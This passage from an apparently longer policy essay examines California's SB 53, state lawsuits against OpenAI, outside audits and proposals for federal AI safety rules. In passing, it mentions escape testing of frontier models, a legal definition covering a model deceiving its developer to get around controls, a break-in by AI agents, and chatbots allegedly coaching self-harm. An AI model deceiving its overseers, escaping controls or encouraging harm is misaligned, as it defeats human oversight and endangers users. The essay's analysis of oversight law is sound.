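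Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave a fuller account of the company's precautions. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out of the test environment, and monitors all internal use of models that have access to tools. These measures may help OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary. The claims are also specific enough for the attorney general to check against the company's records.

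As of the last reports in mid-November, no court had ruled on any of this, so it isn't yet clear from this case whether consumer law will hold AI developers to their safety statements. If Bonta wins on fraud, companies might keep their promises, or they might make fewer. SB 53 limits the second option a little, because it requires large developers to publish something.

### Consumer suits in other states

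At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed its case, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

In a suit filed on 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that its product was safe while putting speed and profit ahead of safety. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten counts against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally, under laws on deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

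These suits mostly concern harm to individual users, which falls far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. A company could follow its frontier framework perfectly and still lose them. It could also make a chatbot that is safe for teenagers while failing to test its models for weapons risks.

### Outside checks and proposals to strengthen the law

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The attorney general can sue and the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but both depend heavily on what developers and their employees disclose. New York's RAISE Act, as Gallagher describes it, also makes companies publish and follow frameworks, so it shares the weakness of relying on documents that the companies write.

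Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which the Midas Project can't do from system cards. But an audit only helps if the framework contains something definite to check. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with its legal framework, because she thinks Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. The Illinois audits could therefore achieve as little as Responsible Care's certification.

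She would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as one does for American company accounts under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued against detailed rules. He thinks the flexibility of SB 53 may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best methods. His argument is good on methods but less convincing on reporting, since a developer required to state which tier a model reached could still choose the tests.

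California has taken some steps towards outside assessment. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 813, under which a state agency will set criteria for designating independent organisations to evaluate AI risks. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 with rules on their independence. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that SB 813 doesn't itself oblige developers to hire the designated organisations. California doesn't yet have a general requirement to use them.

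OpenAI supported both bills. In August it had also called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This was a reversal, because *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law. The company may have changed its mind after seeing what its own agents could do, and it may also have wanted to look responsible while the attorney general and the Midas Project were examining its conduct. These motives are compatible, and whether OpenAI supports provisions that would bind it is a better test than its motives.

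OpenAI's federal proposals are some evidence that it does. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a blueprint that OpenAI published in June, which would write the main features of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. In September the company asked Congress for mandatory rules, including common tests and independent evaluations, for the small group of developers, itself included, with the resources to build frontier models. But a federal law could also weaken the existing rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In March the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

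*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, takes the most favourable view of SB 53, which it sees as a way to produce evidence. Because legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, the report favours letting companies design their own risk management at first, provided that government bodies can verify their claims.

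One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, who was on the advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. The writers recognise that the law is unfinished. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and they want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

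Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the risk of catastrophe materially increases. A developer may therefore not have to report a break-in by AI agents that injures nobody, even if regulators could learn a lot from it.

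From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employee complaints. Both reports will contain only anonymised totals, so outsiders will learn roughly how often something went wrong but not which developer had promised in its framework to prevent it.
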